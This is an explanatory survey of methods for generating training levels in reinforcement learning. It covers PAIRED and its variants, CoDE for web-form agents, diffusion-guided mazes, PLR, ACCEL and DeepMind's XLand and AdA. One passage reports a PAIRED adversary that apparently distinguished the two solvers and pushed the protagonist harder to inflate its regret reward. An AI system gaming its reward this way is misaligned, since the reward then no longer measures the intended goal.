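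In the hopping robot experiment, PAIRED's teacher made hopping harder but, unlike the minimax adversary at full strength, kept it possible. When the researchers later changed the robot's mass and the friction of the ground, robots trained with PAIRED coped better than those trained against the minimax adversary. The experiment didn't include domain randomisation, the usual way to prepare a robot for changes like these.

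The teacher in this experiment knew only how many steps had passed, and it applied the same forces to both solvers. Without this restriction, a teacher could raise the regret by treating the solvers differently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an adversary that pushed the protagonist harder than the antagonist.

### Flexible PAIRED and web pages

Dennis and colleagues also anticipated that PAIRED's curriculum would stop getting harder if the antagonist stopped improving, because the teacher can't earn any reward from levels beyond the antagonist's ability. They therefore tried flexible PAIRED, where the solver that does better on each level serves as the antagonist. They also tried using larger populations of solvers and teachers.

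In the mazes, both versions did worse than ordinary PAIRED but better than domain randomisation and the minimax adversary. Dennis and colleagues suggest that they fell short of ordinary PAIRED because the teacher can't coordinate consistently with the antagonist when the agent in that role keeps changing. Theorem 2 requires the two to act together.

On a different task, flexible PAIRED did better than the original. In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) trained agents to fill in forms on websites. An agent gets an instruction, such as a departure date of Friday and a destination of Los Angeles. At each step, it picks an element of the page, such as a text box, and a piece of the instruction to enter there. It earns a share of a point for each correct entry, loses a little for every step, and gets 1 at the end for completing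 the task or −1 for failing.

The teacher builds the training websites from 40 ready-made parts. Twenty-six are active, such as a box for a first name, and add an item to the agent's instruction. The other 14 are passive, such as menus and footers, and mostly distract the agent. The teacher first chooses the number of pages, then repeatedly picks a part and a page to put it on. It can also skip a turn, which keeps the website simpler.

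If the two agents have returns R_A and R_P, the teacher's reward is

regret = max(R_A, R_P) − 0.5 × (R_A + R_P)

The flexible reward equals half the absolute difference between the two agents' returns. If the agents score 0.2 and 0.8, the teacher receives 0.3, whichever agent scored higher. Under the original rule, the teacher would receive 0.6 if the antagonist scored 0.8 and −0.6 if the protagonist did. The flexible reward is never negative, and it is positive on any level where the agents' returns differ.

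It still fails when neither agent has learned anything. On a shopping page with dozens of elements and one useful button, both agents collect almost the same penalties and the regret is close to zero. Gur and colleagues therefore added a second term, the budget, which trains the teacher to minimise

R × Σ log(probability of skipping a turn)

where R is the better agent's return and the sum runs over the teacher's turns. The logarithms are negative. If R is positive, the teacher can lower the total by skipping less, which puts more parts on the pages. If R is negative, it lowers the total by skipping more, and the websites become simpler.

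The researchers tested the agents on websites they had never seen, including a login page, a flight-booking form and a shop, each at four levels of difficulty. Original PAIRED failed to learn this task. The flexible reward did considerably better, and the budget helped both versions. With both changes, the agents completed more than 80 per cent of tasks at the easiest level. Jaques and Dennis report an overall success rate of 75 per cent, four times that of the best other curriculum.

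The follow-up from 2022 developed this into a method called CoDE (Compositional Design of Environments). It averages each agent's return over several episodes before comparing them, and it replaces the budget with two hand-set thresholds. If the best agent's return is above the upper threshold, the teacher earns more for a more complicated website. If it is below the lower one, the teacher loses more for a more complicated website. These are the success rates on unseen websites:

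| Website | PAIRED | Teacher rewarded for changes in the agent's return | CoDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 20% | 23% | 92% |
| Address | 8% | 15% | 98% |
| Payment | 16% | 7% | 93% |
| Flight booking | 20% | 2% | 95% |
| Shopping | 6% | 6% | 95% |

PAIRED and CoDE each used two agents, so CoDE's advantage doesn't come from a larger population. Most of it seems to come from the difficulty term. When the agents are struggling and have similar returns, both the original and flexible forms of regret give the teacher very little to learn from. The difficulty term alone was enough for easier sites like the payment page, but combining it with regret worked better on more complicated ones. The results are therefore weaker evidence for regret than the comparison with other curricula suggests. They also don't explain why the flexible reward helped with websites and hurt in mazes, since no experiment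 varied only the coordination between teacher and antagonist.

Gur and colleagues also trained CoDE with 3,500 parts taken from 200 real websites and tested the agents on real sites held out of training. Success ranged from 63 per cent on some login pages to 9 per cent on the hardest payment pages. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the mix of parts, most of which were boxes for usernames, passwords and addresses.

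The difficulty term requires a person to decide what makes a level hard, which PAIRED had not needed. Counting the parts works well enough for web forms, because each active part is one more thing to fill in. In a maze, the number of blocks would be a misleading measure, since a few well-placed walls can make a longer route than fifty scattered ones. Gur and colleagues accept that the number of parts won't always match the difficulty, and that designers then have to rely on regret.

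## Why does PAIRED often train badly, and what helps?

PAIRED did worse in later experiments than its theory suggests. In *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on 12 unfamiliar mazes, and PAIRED's mean solve rate was 8 per cent below that of domain randomisation. PAIRED's guarantees hold only at an equilibrium, and the teacher has to solve a hard reinforcement learning problem to reach it.

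### One reward for a whole maze

The teacher builds one level per episode and gets its only reward after both solvers have attempted that level. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, count more than 169 parameters in a maze, all of which the teacher must set before it gets the reward. A maze's high regret may come from one wall that blocked a shortcut, but the learning rule makes every placement in that maze more probable. Working out which choices earned a reward is called the credit assignment problem, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* identifies it as a remaining difficulty for current methods.

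The solvers also change while the teacher learns. The same maze can earn the teacher 0.8 at one point and nothing once the protagonist has learned to solve it. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, point out that the teacher adapts only through gradual changes to its weights, so it is slow to adjust as the solvers change.

Early in training, PAIRED's teacher may get hardly any reward to learn from, because its two students are both beginners and score about the same on nearly every level. Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022) imitated this in *It Takes Four to Tango* with an artificial reward that was flat except for one small peak. PPO, the policy-gradient method that trains PAIRED's teacher, got stuck on the flat part.

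### Too few designs

One result is entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

A teacher that puts a block on any of 169 squares with equal probability has an entropy of about 5.1. The entropy is 0.69 if it chooses equally between two squares, and 0 if it always picks the same square.

Policy-gradient methods tend to lower a policy's entropy, since they shift probability towards actions that have earned a reward. This does little harm if the best action stays the same. But PAIRED's teacher needs new designs whenever the solvers master the old ones, and once nearly all its probability is on a few designs, it rarely tries others.

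In Mediratta and colleagues' maze experiments, the teacher's entropy collapsed before training finished. When the teacher could place up to 60 blocks, its mazes became steadily emptier, and the solvers did poorly on the test mazes. Chung and colleagues mapped the mazes each method produced and found that PAIRED's fell in one small region of the map.

Many reinforcement-learning systems include an entropy bonus to prevent this. Dennis and colleagues tried different bonus sizes in a limited search over settings, and the best version of PAIRED they found had a bonus of zero.

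### Simple tracks that one solver never learns

PAIRED failed differently in CarRacing, where the teacher sets 12 points that define a track for the solvers to drive. Jiang and colleagues found that PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist. Mediratta and colleagues found that, early in training, the teacher produced tracks on which the protagonist did badly, and the protagonist never recovered. After about 2 million steps, the tracks became much simpler. The antagonist continued to drive them well, but the protagonist's returns levelled off. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive round a simple circular track.

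By the argument for regret in the previous section, the protagonist should learn the easy track, and the teacher should then move on to a harder one. But if the protagonist doesn't learn it, the teacher's reward stays at the full gap between the two solvers' scores, and training doesn't push the teacher to change the track.

Mediratta and colleagues take this as a sign that the wrong sequence of early tasks can leave an agent unable to learn. But the antagonist learned to drive using the same algorithm on the same tracks, so the tracks alone can't explain the failure. It seems more likely that the teacher exploited a small early difference between the solvers, perhaps due to luck, because its reward favoured tracks that kept the difference large.

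### An adversary that told the solvers apart

PAIRED's reward approximates regret only if both solvers attempt the same level. In the mazes they do, because the adversary finishes building the level before either solver moves. *AI Finds A Way* describes a failed attempt by Dennis and colleagues to train with PAIRED on a robot-control task in which the adversary could change a joint's resistance during the episode. The adversary appeared to distinguish between the solvers, applying noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist.

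The adversary can increase its reward by treating the two solvers differently. Suppose they are equally good and would each score 60 under the same forces. If the adversary treats them alike, its reward, the gap between their scores, is 0. If it helps the antagonist score 90 and holds the protagonist to 0, its reward is 90. The antagonist also benefits, since it too is trained to widen the gap, and neither solver has to improve.

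The researchers never fully determined how the adversary told the two solvers apart. Once the solvers began to move differently, the robot's current state may have shown which one was controlling it. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that the adversary could identify. The hopping-robot experiment in the previous section ruled this out by preventing its adversary from reacting to anything the robot did.

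### Adding entropy and imitation

The simplest fix Mediratta and colleagues tried was adding an entropy bonus to the objectives of the teacher and both solvers. In the mazes with up to 60 blocks, they weighted the bonus by 0.05 for the teacher and 0.005 for each solver.

They also used imitation to help a protagonist that has fallen behind. The antagonist can already do the tasks that the protagonist fails, so it can serve as a demonstrator, much as Alice does for Bob in OpenAI's robot experiments. In addition to its ordinary loss, the protagonist minimises

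Σ π_A(a|s) log(π_A(a|s) / π_P(a|s))

averaged over the states s that it visits. Here π_A and π_P are the probabilities that the antagonist and the protagonist give to action a. The sum is zero when the solvers agree completely and grows as they diverge. In a two-way version, the antagonist copies the protagonist too.

To test these changes, the researchers trained solvers on mazes with 25 blocks, five times per method, and then gave them 12 unfamiliar mazes. The comparison method, Robust PLR, has no learned teacher and replays random levels on which it estimates high regret. The table shows mean solve rates, including those for the two difficult mazes from earlier sections:

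| Training method | All 12 mazes | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| One-way imitation | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-way imitation | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy bonus and one-way imitation | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Entropy bonus and two-way imitation | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Robust PLR | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

The entropy bonus nearly doubled PAIRED's average. Both the teacher and the solvers received it, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from more varied mazes and how much from solvers that explored more.

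Imitation without the entropy bonus hurt performance, and adding two-way imitation to the bonus worked slightly worse than the bonus alone. Mediratta and colleagues note that the solvers had nearly equal returns on these sparse mazes, which left them little to learn from each other. Copying may also have done harm by closing the gap between the solvers' returns, which the teacher's reward depends on. Du and colleagues observe that two identical solvers would give the teacher no signal on any task. In the mazes with up to 60 blocks, the entropy bonus worked best without imitation and brought PAIRED much closer to ACCEL, the method that mutates levels.

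In CarRacing, where the protagonist really had fallen behind, the entropy bonus was enough to get the teacher away from the simple tracks, and adding two-way imitation produced the best solvers. They beat Robust PLR by a clear margin on tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. So PAIRED can compete with methods that have no learned teacher, but the right kind of imitation depends on the environment and has to be found by trial and error. Jiang and colleagues had already recovered more complex tracks with REPAIRED, a method that replays the PAIRED teacher's earlier levels.

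Mediratta and colleagues replaced the teacher network with evolutionary search, which makes random edits to levels and favours those with the largest gap between the solvers. This avoids the teacher's learning problem, but in the mazes the search worked less well than the entropy bonus. On walking courses like POET's, it did better than PAIRED but worse than ACCEL, which makes the same kind of random edits and estimates regret from one solver's prediction errors instead. The gap between two solvers may therefore be a poor guide to which levels are worth keeping.

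### Two teachers and two solvers

Du and colleagues tried to prevent one solver from falling behind by giving each solver a teacher on its side. Their system, Curriculum Self Play (CuSP), has solvers A and B and teachers G_A and G_B. The teachers set goals, such as a target position for a ball, and both solvers attempt every goal. If the solvers' returns are R_A and R_B, the teachers' rewards are

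G_A: R_A − R_B

G_B: R_B − R_A

Suppose B has fallen behind. A always reaches the nearby, middling and distant goals, while B always reaches the nearby one, reaches the middling one half the time and never reaches the distant one. If each success is worth 1 point, G_A scores highest by setting the distant goal, as PAIRED's teacher would. G_B loses 1 point for the distant goal, half a point for the middling one and nothing for the nearby one, so it sets the nearby goal, and B still gets some practice at things it can do.

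A goal is also a single choice of two or three numbers, so the teacher doesn't have to work out which of many steps earned the reward. Du and colleagues trained both teachers with Soft Actor-Critic, which has a built-in entropy bonus and had found the peak in their artificial landscape. It learns from a store of past goals and their regrets. The regrets go out of date as the solvers change, so CuSP refreshes them using the solvers' predictions of how well they would do. If B forgets how to reach a goal, the stored regret rises and G_A becomes more likely to set that goal again. G_B does the same when A forgets.

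On a task where a simulated arm had to toss a ball, a single teacher with PAIRED's reward ended up setting goals only in the corners of the permitted area. Adding a second teacher, which gives the method its symmetry and its name, helped only slightly. Results improved much more with the entropy bonus and the refreshed store of goals. With only three runs per version, the smaller differences are uncertain. On a walking task, the full system reached distant goals that walkers trained with Goal GAN, random goals or an Alice-and-Bob scheme did not, though its walker partly used its torso to get there.

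Unlike the original Alice and Bob, CuSP needs someone to specify the space of possible goals in advance. It also relies on the solvers' predictions of their own returns, which are inaccurate early in training. And because it chooses only goals, it doesn't show how to train a teacher that has to design a whole maze.

### Steering a diffusion model

Chung and colleagues generate mazes with a diffusion model instead of training a teacher by reinforcement learning. A diffusion model is a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples by removing a little noise at a time. Before training the solver, they train the model on 10 million random mazes with 0 to 60 blocks. Without further guidance, it would produce more random mazes.

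To steer it, a second network, the environment critic, looks at a maze and predicts the range of returns that the current solver would get there. The system then estimates regret as

regret ≈ average of the solver's best returns − average of all its returns

The critic is a neural network, so the system can calculate how a small change to the maze would affect this estimate. At each step of removing noise, it nudges the maze in the direction that raises the estimate. The aim is to produce each maze with a probability proportional to

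exp(ω × regret)

where ω sets the strength of the steering. With ω = 2, a maze with a regret of 1 is about 7.4 times as likely as one with a regret of 0. Low-regret mazes still appear, which keeps the levels varied. The diffusion model's weights stay fixed, so it can't forget how to make most kinds of maze, as PAIRED's teacher effectively does. There is also no antagonist for the system to favour.

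After 250 million steps, solvers trained this way solved 85 per cent of trials on the 12 test mazes, compared with 72 per cent for ACCEL and 63 per cent for the same diffusion model without steering. ACCEL spends many of its steps evaluating levels without learning from them, so its solver gets fewer updates. When Chung and colleagues halved their method's steps to match the number of updates, it also scored 72 per cent.

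On a walking task, most random courses were too hard for a beginner, so the steered model made its courses easier. Only its solver earned positive returns during training. PAIRED had the lowest score on every test course except the easiest.

The method assumes that the solver's own best attempts show what is possible on a level. If the solver always fails a solvable maze, the regret estimate is zero, just as PAIRED's estimate is zero when both of its solvers fail. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate may be far from the true regret, and that the critic always reflects the solver before its latest update. The designer also needs a way to generate many random levels at the start. *Scaling Multi-Agent Environment Co-Design with Diffusion Models* applies similar steering to a different problem, finding layouts in which a team of agents performs well.

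### A teacher that sees the solver's test scores

PAIRED's teacher learns about the solvers only from its reward. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) also shows the teacher the solver's scores on 10 or 15 fixed evaluation levels, as a summary of the solver's policy. The teacher uses these scores to choose the next training level, and the system measures them again after the solver has practised on it. The teacher can therefore respond to a change in the solver without first updating its own weights.

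The teacher's reward is

Σ(s′ᵢ − sᵢ) − η × cv

where sᵢ and s′ᵢ are the scores on evaluation level i before and after practice. The coefficient of variation, cv, is the standard deviation of the score changes divided by their mean, and η sets its weight. If two scores each rise by 0.2, the total gain is 0.4 and cv is 0. If one rises by 0.5 and the other falls by 0.1, the gain is again 0.4 but cv is about 2.1, so the teacher earns less. This discourages training that improves one skill at the expense of another. It can also make the reward erratic, because cv becomes enormous when the average change is close to zero.

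Since the reward measures progress instead of regret, the system needs no antagonist. But every step of the teacher's learning requires a round of solver training. To reduce this training, Li and colleagues use a diffusion model to predict how a solver's scores would change after practice on a given level, and train the teacher partly on these predictions. The teacher still needs about 2,500 real levels, 50 for each of 50 successive solvers. After that it can train a new solver with only 50 levels.

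Under this tight budget, the new teacher's solvers did better than those of PAIRED and ACCEL at landing a spacecraft, walking and solving mazes. PAIRED's results varied widely between runs. Without the synthetic experience, the new teacher only matched ACCEL on the landing and maze tasks. The budget suits the new method, which is built to reuse its teacher, while ACCEL normally trains one solver for much longer.

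The method assumes that a small change to a level causes only a small change in the solver's score, so a few evaluation levels can represent all the others. This is reasonable for gravity or the height of a stump, but in a maze one extra wall can seal off the goal. In their maze experiment, Li and colleagues had the teacher choose only broad features such as size and structure, and ChatGPT generated a matching maze. They acknowledge that their teacher may be inefficient when it has many parameters to set, which was also one of PAIRED's problems.

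### Can the solver keep learning?

These redesigns all change which levels the solver gets. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, looked at what happens inside the solver. A solver trained with PPO learns to predict its return, and when the mix of levels shifts, the correct predictions shift too, so the network has to keep revising its own. In an adaptive curriculum, the solver's results also influence which levels come next, so a solver that starts learning badly may get levels that suit it even less.

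They studied this in Kinetix, a collection of physics puzzles made of shapes, joints and thrusters, mostly using PLR, the replay method from which Robust PLR developed. PLR's solvers earned higher returns than solvers trained on random levels, but their predictions were worse at ranking good outcomes above bad ones, and their internal representations of different situations were more alike. The networks' weights kept growing as training went on. In the most complex puzzles, PLR kept giving high priority to levels the solver could rarely solve.

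Obando-Ceron and colleagues then changed the solver but not the rule for choosing levels. They capped the size of the network's weights and had the network predict probabilities for a range of possible returns instead of a single number. These changes improved results with PLR, with ACCEL and with a method that selects levels by learnability. When they extended training on the simplest puzzles from 2 to 5 billion steps, the ordinary solver's returns fell while the modified solver's kept rising.

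The changes also helped solvers trained by domain randomisation, whose distribution of levels never shifts, so an adaptive curriculum can't be the only cause of the deterioration. Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't claim that it is a cause, and their experiments didn't include PAIRED. If one of PAIRED's two solvers lost the ability to learn before the other did, the teacher would earn a reward for the resulting gap. This might be why the protagonist in CarRacing never caught up, but neither group tested it.

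## Can selecting and editing levels replace a learned designer?

Robust PLR and ACCEL, the methods that the improved versions of PAIRED had to compete with, have no learned teacher. They generate levels at random or make random changes to old ones, and rely on choosing well among the results. Both grew out of PLR, which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020).

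PLR requires little from the environment beyond the ability to recreate a level that the solver has already played, usually from a stored random seed. It needs no information about what the level contains and no control over how the environment generates it.

### Keeping the levels worth repeating

At the start of each episode, PLR either draws a new level or replays an old one. It then scores the level by estimating how much the solver could still learn there. The original score is the average size of the solver's errors in predicting its own return. On a level at the edge of its ability, the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, so its predictions are often wrong. On a level that is far too hard or already mastered, the result is always the same, and the solver soon predicts it correctly. PLR therefore favours intermediate difficulty, as Goal GAN does, but without counting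 successes or setting limits by hand.

For replay, PLR ranks the levels by score and gives the level with rank k a weight of

(1/k)^(1/β)

where β controls how strongly it favours the top of the list. With three levels and β = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the probabilities are 55, 27 and 18 per cent. The main experiments used β = 0.1, which raises each weight to the tenth power and gives the top level 99.9 per cent. But scores go out of date as the solver changes. PLR therefore makes a tenth of its replay choices by age instead, favouring levels that it hasn't used for a long time. The method helped only when it used both scores and age.

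The main test was Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with program-generated levels. Solvers trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones. On average, PLR's solvers scored 28 per cent higher than solvers that practised the same levels in uniformly random order, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. Choosing levels by the recent change in the solver's return, a measure of progress, gained only 3 per cent over random order. In a harder version of the obstructed maze from the AMIGo experiments, PLR's solvers did better with 6,000 training levels than uniformly trained solvers did with all 4 billion. The levels that PLR chose also became harder over time, although it had no information about their difficulty.

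### Two scores that stand in for regret

Prediction error can be large even when there is no regret, as when the solver expects to succeed on an impossible level and fails. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried two other scores, both of which need only one solver.

The first is positive value loss. Let V_t be the return that the solver predicts at step t, and let r_t be the reward it gets there. The surprise at that step is

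δ_t = r_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t

and the score is the average over all steps of

max(δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …, 0)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later surprises. If both are 1, the sum is the return the solver got from step t onwards minus the return it predicted. The score counts only results that were better than predicted.

The second score, maximum Monte Carlo, is the average over all steps of

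R_max − V_t

where R_max is the best return that the solver has ever had on that level.

An example episode has three steps, with γ and λ both equal to 1. The solver's predictions are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and its best earlier return on the level is 0.95. In one version, the solver reaches the goal on the last step and gets 0.9, and in the other it runs out of time and gets 0.

| Step | Predicted return | Actual minus predicted, if it succeeds | Actual minus predicted, if it fails |
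|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

Averaging over the steps gives these scores:

| Score | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original PLR score (size of the error) | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Positive value loss | 0.53 | 0 |
| Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Positive value loss drops to zero after a failure, even though the solver has done much better on this level before. Maximum Monte Carlo still reflects the earlier success and falls only when the solver predicts returns close to the best it has achieved.

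If the goal of a maze is walled off, every return is 0, and both scores are 0 once the solver predicts this. But the same is true of a solvable maze that the solver has never solved. PLR, like PAIRED, therefore depends on some early success, which in PLR has to come on randomly drawn levels.

### A generator and a curator

Jiang and colleagues describe PLR and PAIRED as special cases of a scheme they call dual curriculum design. It has two teachers, a generator that makes new levels and a curator that chooses which old levels to replay.

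| Method | Generator | Curator |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Random | None |
| PAIRED | Trained to maximise regret | None |
| PLR | Random | Replays high-scoring levels |
| REPAIRED | Trained to maximise regret | Replays high-scoring levels |

A trained generator such as PAIRED's teacher can create new levels but adapts slowly, while a curator can switch levels at once but can only choose from those that already exist.

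This description also allowed Jiang and colleagues to analyse PLR as a game. Suppose that a share p of the solver's training episodes come from a curator that always picks the level with the highest regret, and the rest come from a random generator. Let B⁺ and B⁻ be the highest and lowest possible returns. They prove that, in a Nash equilibrium, the solver's worst regret is within

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

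of the smallest worst regret that any policy could have. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and p is 0.5, this comes to 1. No policy's regret can be more than 1 in that case, so the result rules nothing out. With p = 0.9 the solver is within 0.2 of the best, and with p = 1 the difference disappears. (In the sentence after the theorem, the paper switches to using p for the share of new levels.)

The bound is pessimistic, but random levels really can pull a solver away from the minimax regret policy. Jiang and colleagues construct an example, given here with p = 0.5 and a large number of levels:

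| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Every other level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in level 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist in level 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise favouring level 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Compromise favouring level 2 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

A solver that chooses one of the two specialists at random for each episode averages 0.5 on levels 1 and 2, and its worst regret is 0.5, the lowest possible. The curator would give it only those two levels, but half of its episodes come from the random generator, which nearly always draws other levels, where both specialists score 0. Over all its training, the solver would average about 0.25 with the specialists and 0.26 with the compromises, so it learns to alternate between the compromises, and its worst regret rises to 0.74.

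PLR has to keep drawing new levels so that the curator has fresh ones to choose from. In Robust PLR, the solver still plays each new level, but the system uses that episode only to score the level and decide whether to store it. The solver's weights change only after replayed levels, so it learns only from levels the curator chose. If half the episodes are new levels, this discards half of the training data, which Jiang and colleagues call counterintuitive.

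The guarantee still depends on conditions that don't hold in practice. The curator would need access to the true regret, and its store would need to contain the worst level. In the maze experiments, the store held 4,000 levels, while the number of possible mazes has dozens of digits. As with PAIRED, there is also no proof that training reaches an equilibrium.

### Mazes and Formula 1 tracks

In the maze experiments, each training level had up to 25 blocks. After 250 million steps, Jiang and colleagues tested ten solvers per method on eight kinds of maze that they hadn't trained on:

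| Method | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Minimax adversary | 0.0 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.4 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 |
| PLR | 0.5 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 |
| Robust PLR, 500 million steps | 0.7 |

Well before 250 million steps, both versions of PLR did significantly better than Dennis and colleagues' PAIRED solvers did after 3 billion steps. In the last row, Robust PLR receives as many weight updates as ordinary PLR, and its advantage over ordinary PLR was statistically significant only under this condition.

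The number of blocks mattered a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues allowed 50 blocks instead of 25, random mazes had enough structure that agents trained with domain randomisation solved nearly all the test mazes after about 500 million steps. The replay methods did no better, and PAIRED did worse. Jiang and colleagues also note that Dennis and colleagues used only 25 blocks for domain randomisation in the original comparison. Some of PAIRED's lead over random levels may have come from having more blocks.

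The second test was CarRacing, where PAIRED's training had collapsed into simple tracks that its protagonist never learned to drive. After 5 million steps, the solvers drove on copies of 20 Formula 1 circuits:

| Method | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Robust PLR | 534 |
| PLR | 408 |
| Domain randomisation | 341 |
| REPAIRED | 293 |
| PAIRED | 19 |

Robust PLR clearly beat PLR with half as many weight updates. It also beat an earlier agent that had a more sophisticated network and scored 477 after more than 200 times as many steps, although that score came from a single training run.

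The most direct comparison between a learned designer and a random one is between REPAIRED and Robust PLR. REPAIRED works like Robust PLR, except that PAIRED's teacher makes the new levels. PAIRED's two solvers attempt them without learning, and each then trains on its own store of replayed levels. In theory this is at least as good, because both teachers now maximise regret and neither pulls the solver towards average performance. Replay greatly improved PAIRED, but REPAIRED still did worse than Robust PLR in both environments, and on the race tracks it didn't match domain randomisation either. The race-track results are harder to compare, because REPAIRED also used a different score there.

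Jiang and colleagues suggest that regret in these environments may depend on only a few features of a level, which would let random draws find high-regret levels quickly. Random search also saves time because it doesn't train a teacher. A maze run took about 160 hours with PAIRED, 100 with PLR and 40 with domain randomisation. But Mediratta and colleagues' improved version of PAIRED later beat Robust PLR on the tracks, so the earlier result there doesn't rule out learned designers.

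### Editing what already works

PLR can keep a good level but can't build on it. If a maze with one long corridor turns out to be useful, PLR gets a maze with two only if the generator happens to produce one. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) added mutation to Robust PLR and called the result ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels).

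ACCEL usually starts with very simple levels, such as empty rooms. Each round of replay then has four steps:

1. The curator picks a high-scoring level, and the solver trains on it.
2. ACCEL makes a few random edits to the level, such as adding or removing a block or moving the goal.
3. The solver plays the edited level without learning from it.
4. ACCEL calculates positive value loss for both versions and stores whichever score high enough.

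ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret, and therefore that small changes to a useful level often produce other useful levels. This assumption fails when a single added block seals off the goal. But ACCEL tests each edited level before training on it, and a sealed maze gets a low score once the solver expects to fail there. A bad edit therefore mostly wastes an episode of evaluation. If nearly all edits were bad, ACCEL would be no better than random search.

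In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the levels quickly acquired more blocks and longer routes than PLR's. After 20,000 updates, Parker-Holder and colleagues tested five solvers per method on 12 unfamiliar mazes:

| Method | Mean solve rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED (about 30,000 updates) | 0.39 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.62 |
| Robust PLR | 0.71 |
| ACCEL, starting from random mazes | 0.88 |
| ACCEL, starting from empty rooms | 0.90 |

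The same solvers then tried mazes of 51 by 51 squares, though they had trained only on 15 by 15. ACCEL's solvers completed 53 per cent of the larger mazes and Robust PLR's completed 25 per cent. The successful solvers had learned to follow the left-hand wall, roughly. At 101 by 101 squares, ACCEL's success rate fell to 7 or 8 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for Robust PLR and domain randomisation.

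Parker-Holder and colleagues also replaced the random edits with a network trained to make edits that raise the score. In a shorter experiment, the mean solve rate was 0.79 with random edits, 0.74 with the trained editor and 0.58 with new random mazes instead of edits. The gap between the two editors is about as large as the measurement uncertainty, so the trained editor may not have been worse, but it showed no gain to justify training it.

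They suggest that editing also helps because it produces groups of levels that look alike but have different solutions. In one group, the goal could be above the agent or to its left, and one level had a wall blocking the route to the left. A solver that memorised one route would fail on the other levels, so it had to learn to look around.

### How ACCEL compares with POET

Like POET, ACCEL mutates levels, but it uses positive value loss instead of hand-set limits on the score. It also trains only one solver, which fits on a single graphics processor.

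On POET's walking courses, ACCEL's solvers averaged a return of 203 across six kinds of test course, compared with 103 for Robust PLR and −3 for PAIRED. When ACCEL began with random courses instead of easy ones, its average fell to 141. The starting point mattered more than it had in mazes, probably because walkers given hard courses too early can learn to stand still, as some did in the POET experiments.

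Parker-Holder and colleagues then graded ACCEL's courses on Wang and colleagues' difficulty scale. As training went on, a growing share of the stored courses reached the top grade, "extremely challenging". ACCEL reached this difficulty without a novelty bonus and with far less experience than POET. It used under 0.05 per cent of POET's interactions according to the paper's introduction, but under 0.5 per cent, for 2.07 billion steps, according to the experiments section.

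ACCEL stores a course when the solver sometimes does better there than it predicted, which a walker can do without reaching the end. Its solvers rarely succeeded on difficult test courses. On newly drawn extremely challenging courses, they succeeded 12 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for Robust PLR. On six courses modelled on POET's own, mean success was between 0 and 3 per cent on five and 12 per cent on the sixth. Nine of the ten solvers succeeded on at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts.

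This comparison puts ACCEL at a disadvantage in one respect, because each POET agent had practised a single course with every obstacle in a fixed place, while ACCEL's solvers faced a new arrangement on each attempt. A fairer test would put POET's agents on new arrangements too. The evidence so far suggests that ACCEL can train one fairly versatile walker with little compute, while POET can find solutions to extreme courses that a single general walker usually can't manage.

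### XLand and AdA

DeepMind had already used level selection on a much larger scale. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world for one to three players. A task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and a choice of opponents or partners. One player might have to hold a purple ball while another tries to keep it out of sight.

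Before training the agent on a new task, the system compared the agent's results with those of a player that did nothing, and it discarded the task unless both sets of results met certain conditions. This check can catch tasks that reward a player for doing nothing. Stooke and colleagues found it particularly important to adjust the tasks to the agent rather than draw them uniformly. Their final agent earned at least some reward on every evaluation task that people could solve, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had never trained on.

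A successor called AdA had to work out unfamiliar rules by trial and error, such as which objects turn into something else when they touch. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) chose its training tasks from a large random sample of more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. The team tested an extended version of XLand's filter and a modified Robust PLR, which kept a fixed number of tasks and replaced the lowest-scoring one whenever a new task scored higher. AdA got up to six tries at each task, and the score counted only the last, because the team wanted tasks that were still difficult after some practice. Both methods strongly improved learning. On new tasks that people had designed, AdA adapted within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players. These projects showed that selection was still worthwhile with very large networks and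 task spaces, but not how a learned designer would have done.

### Where random search should fail

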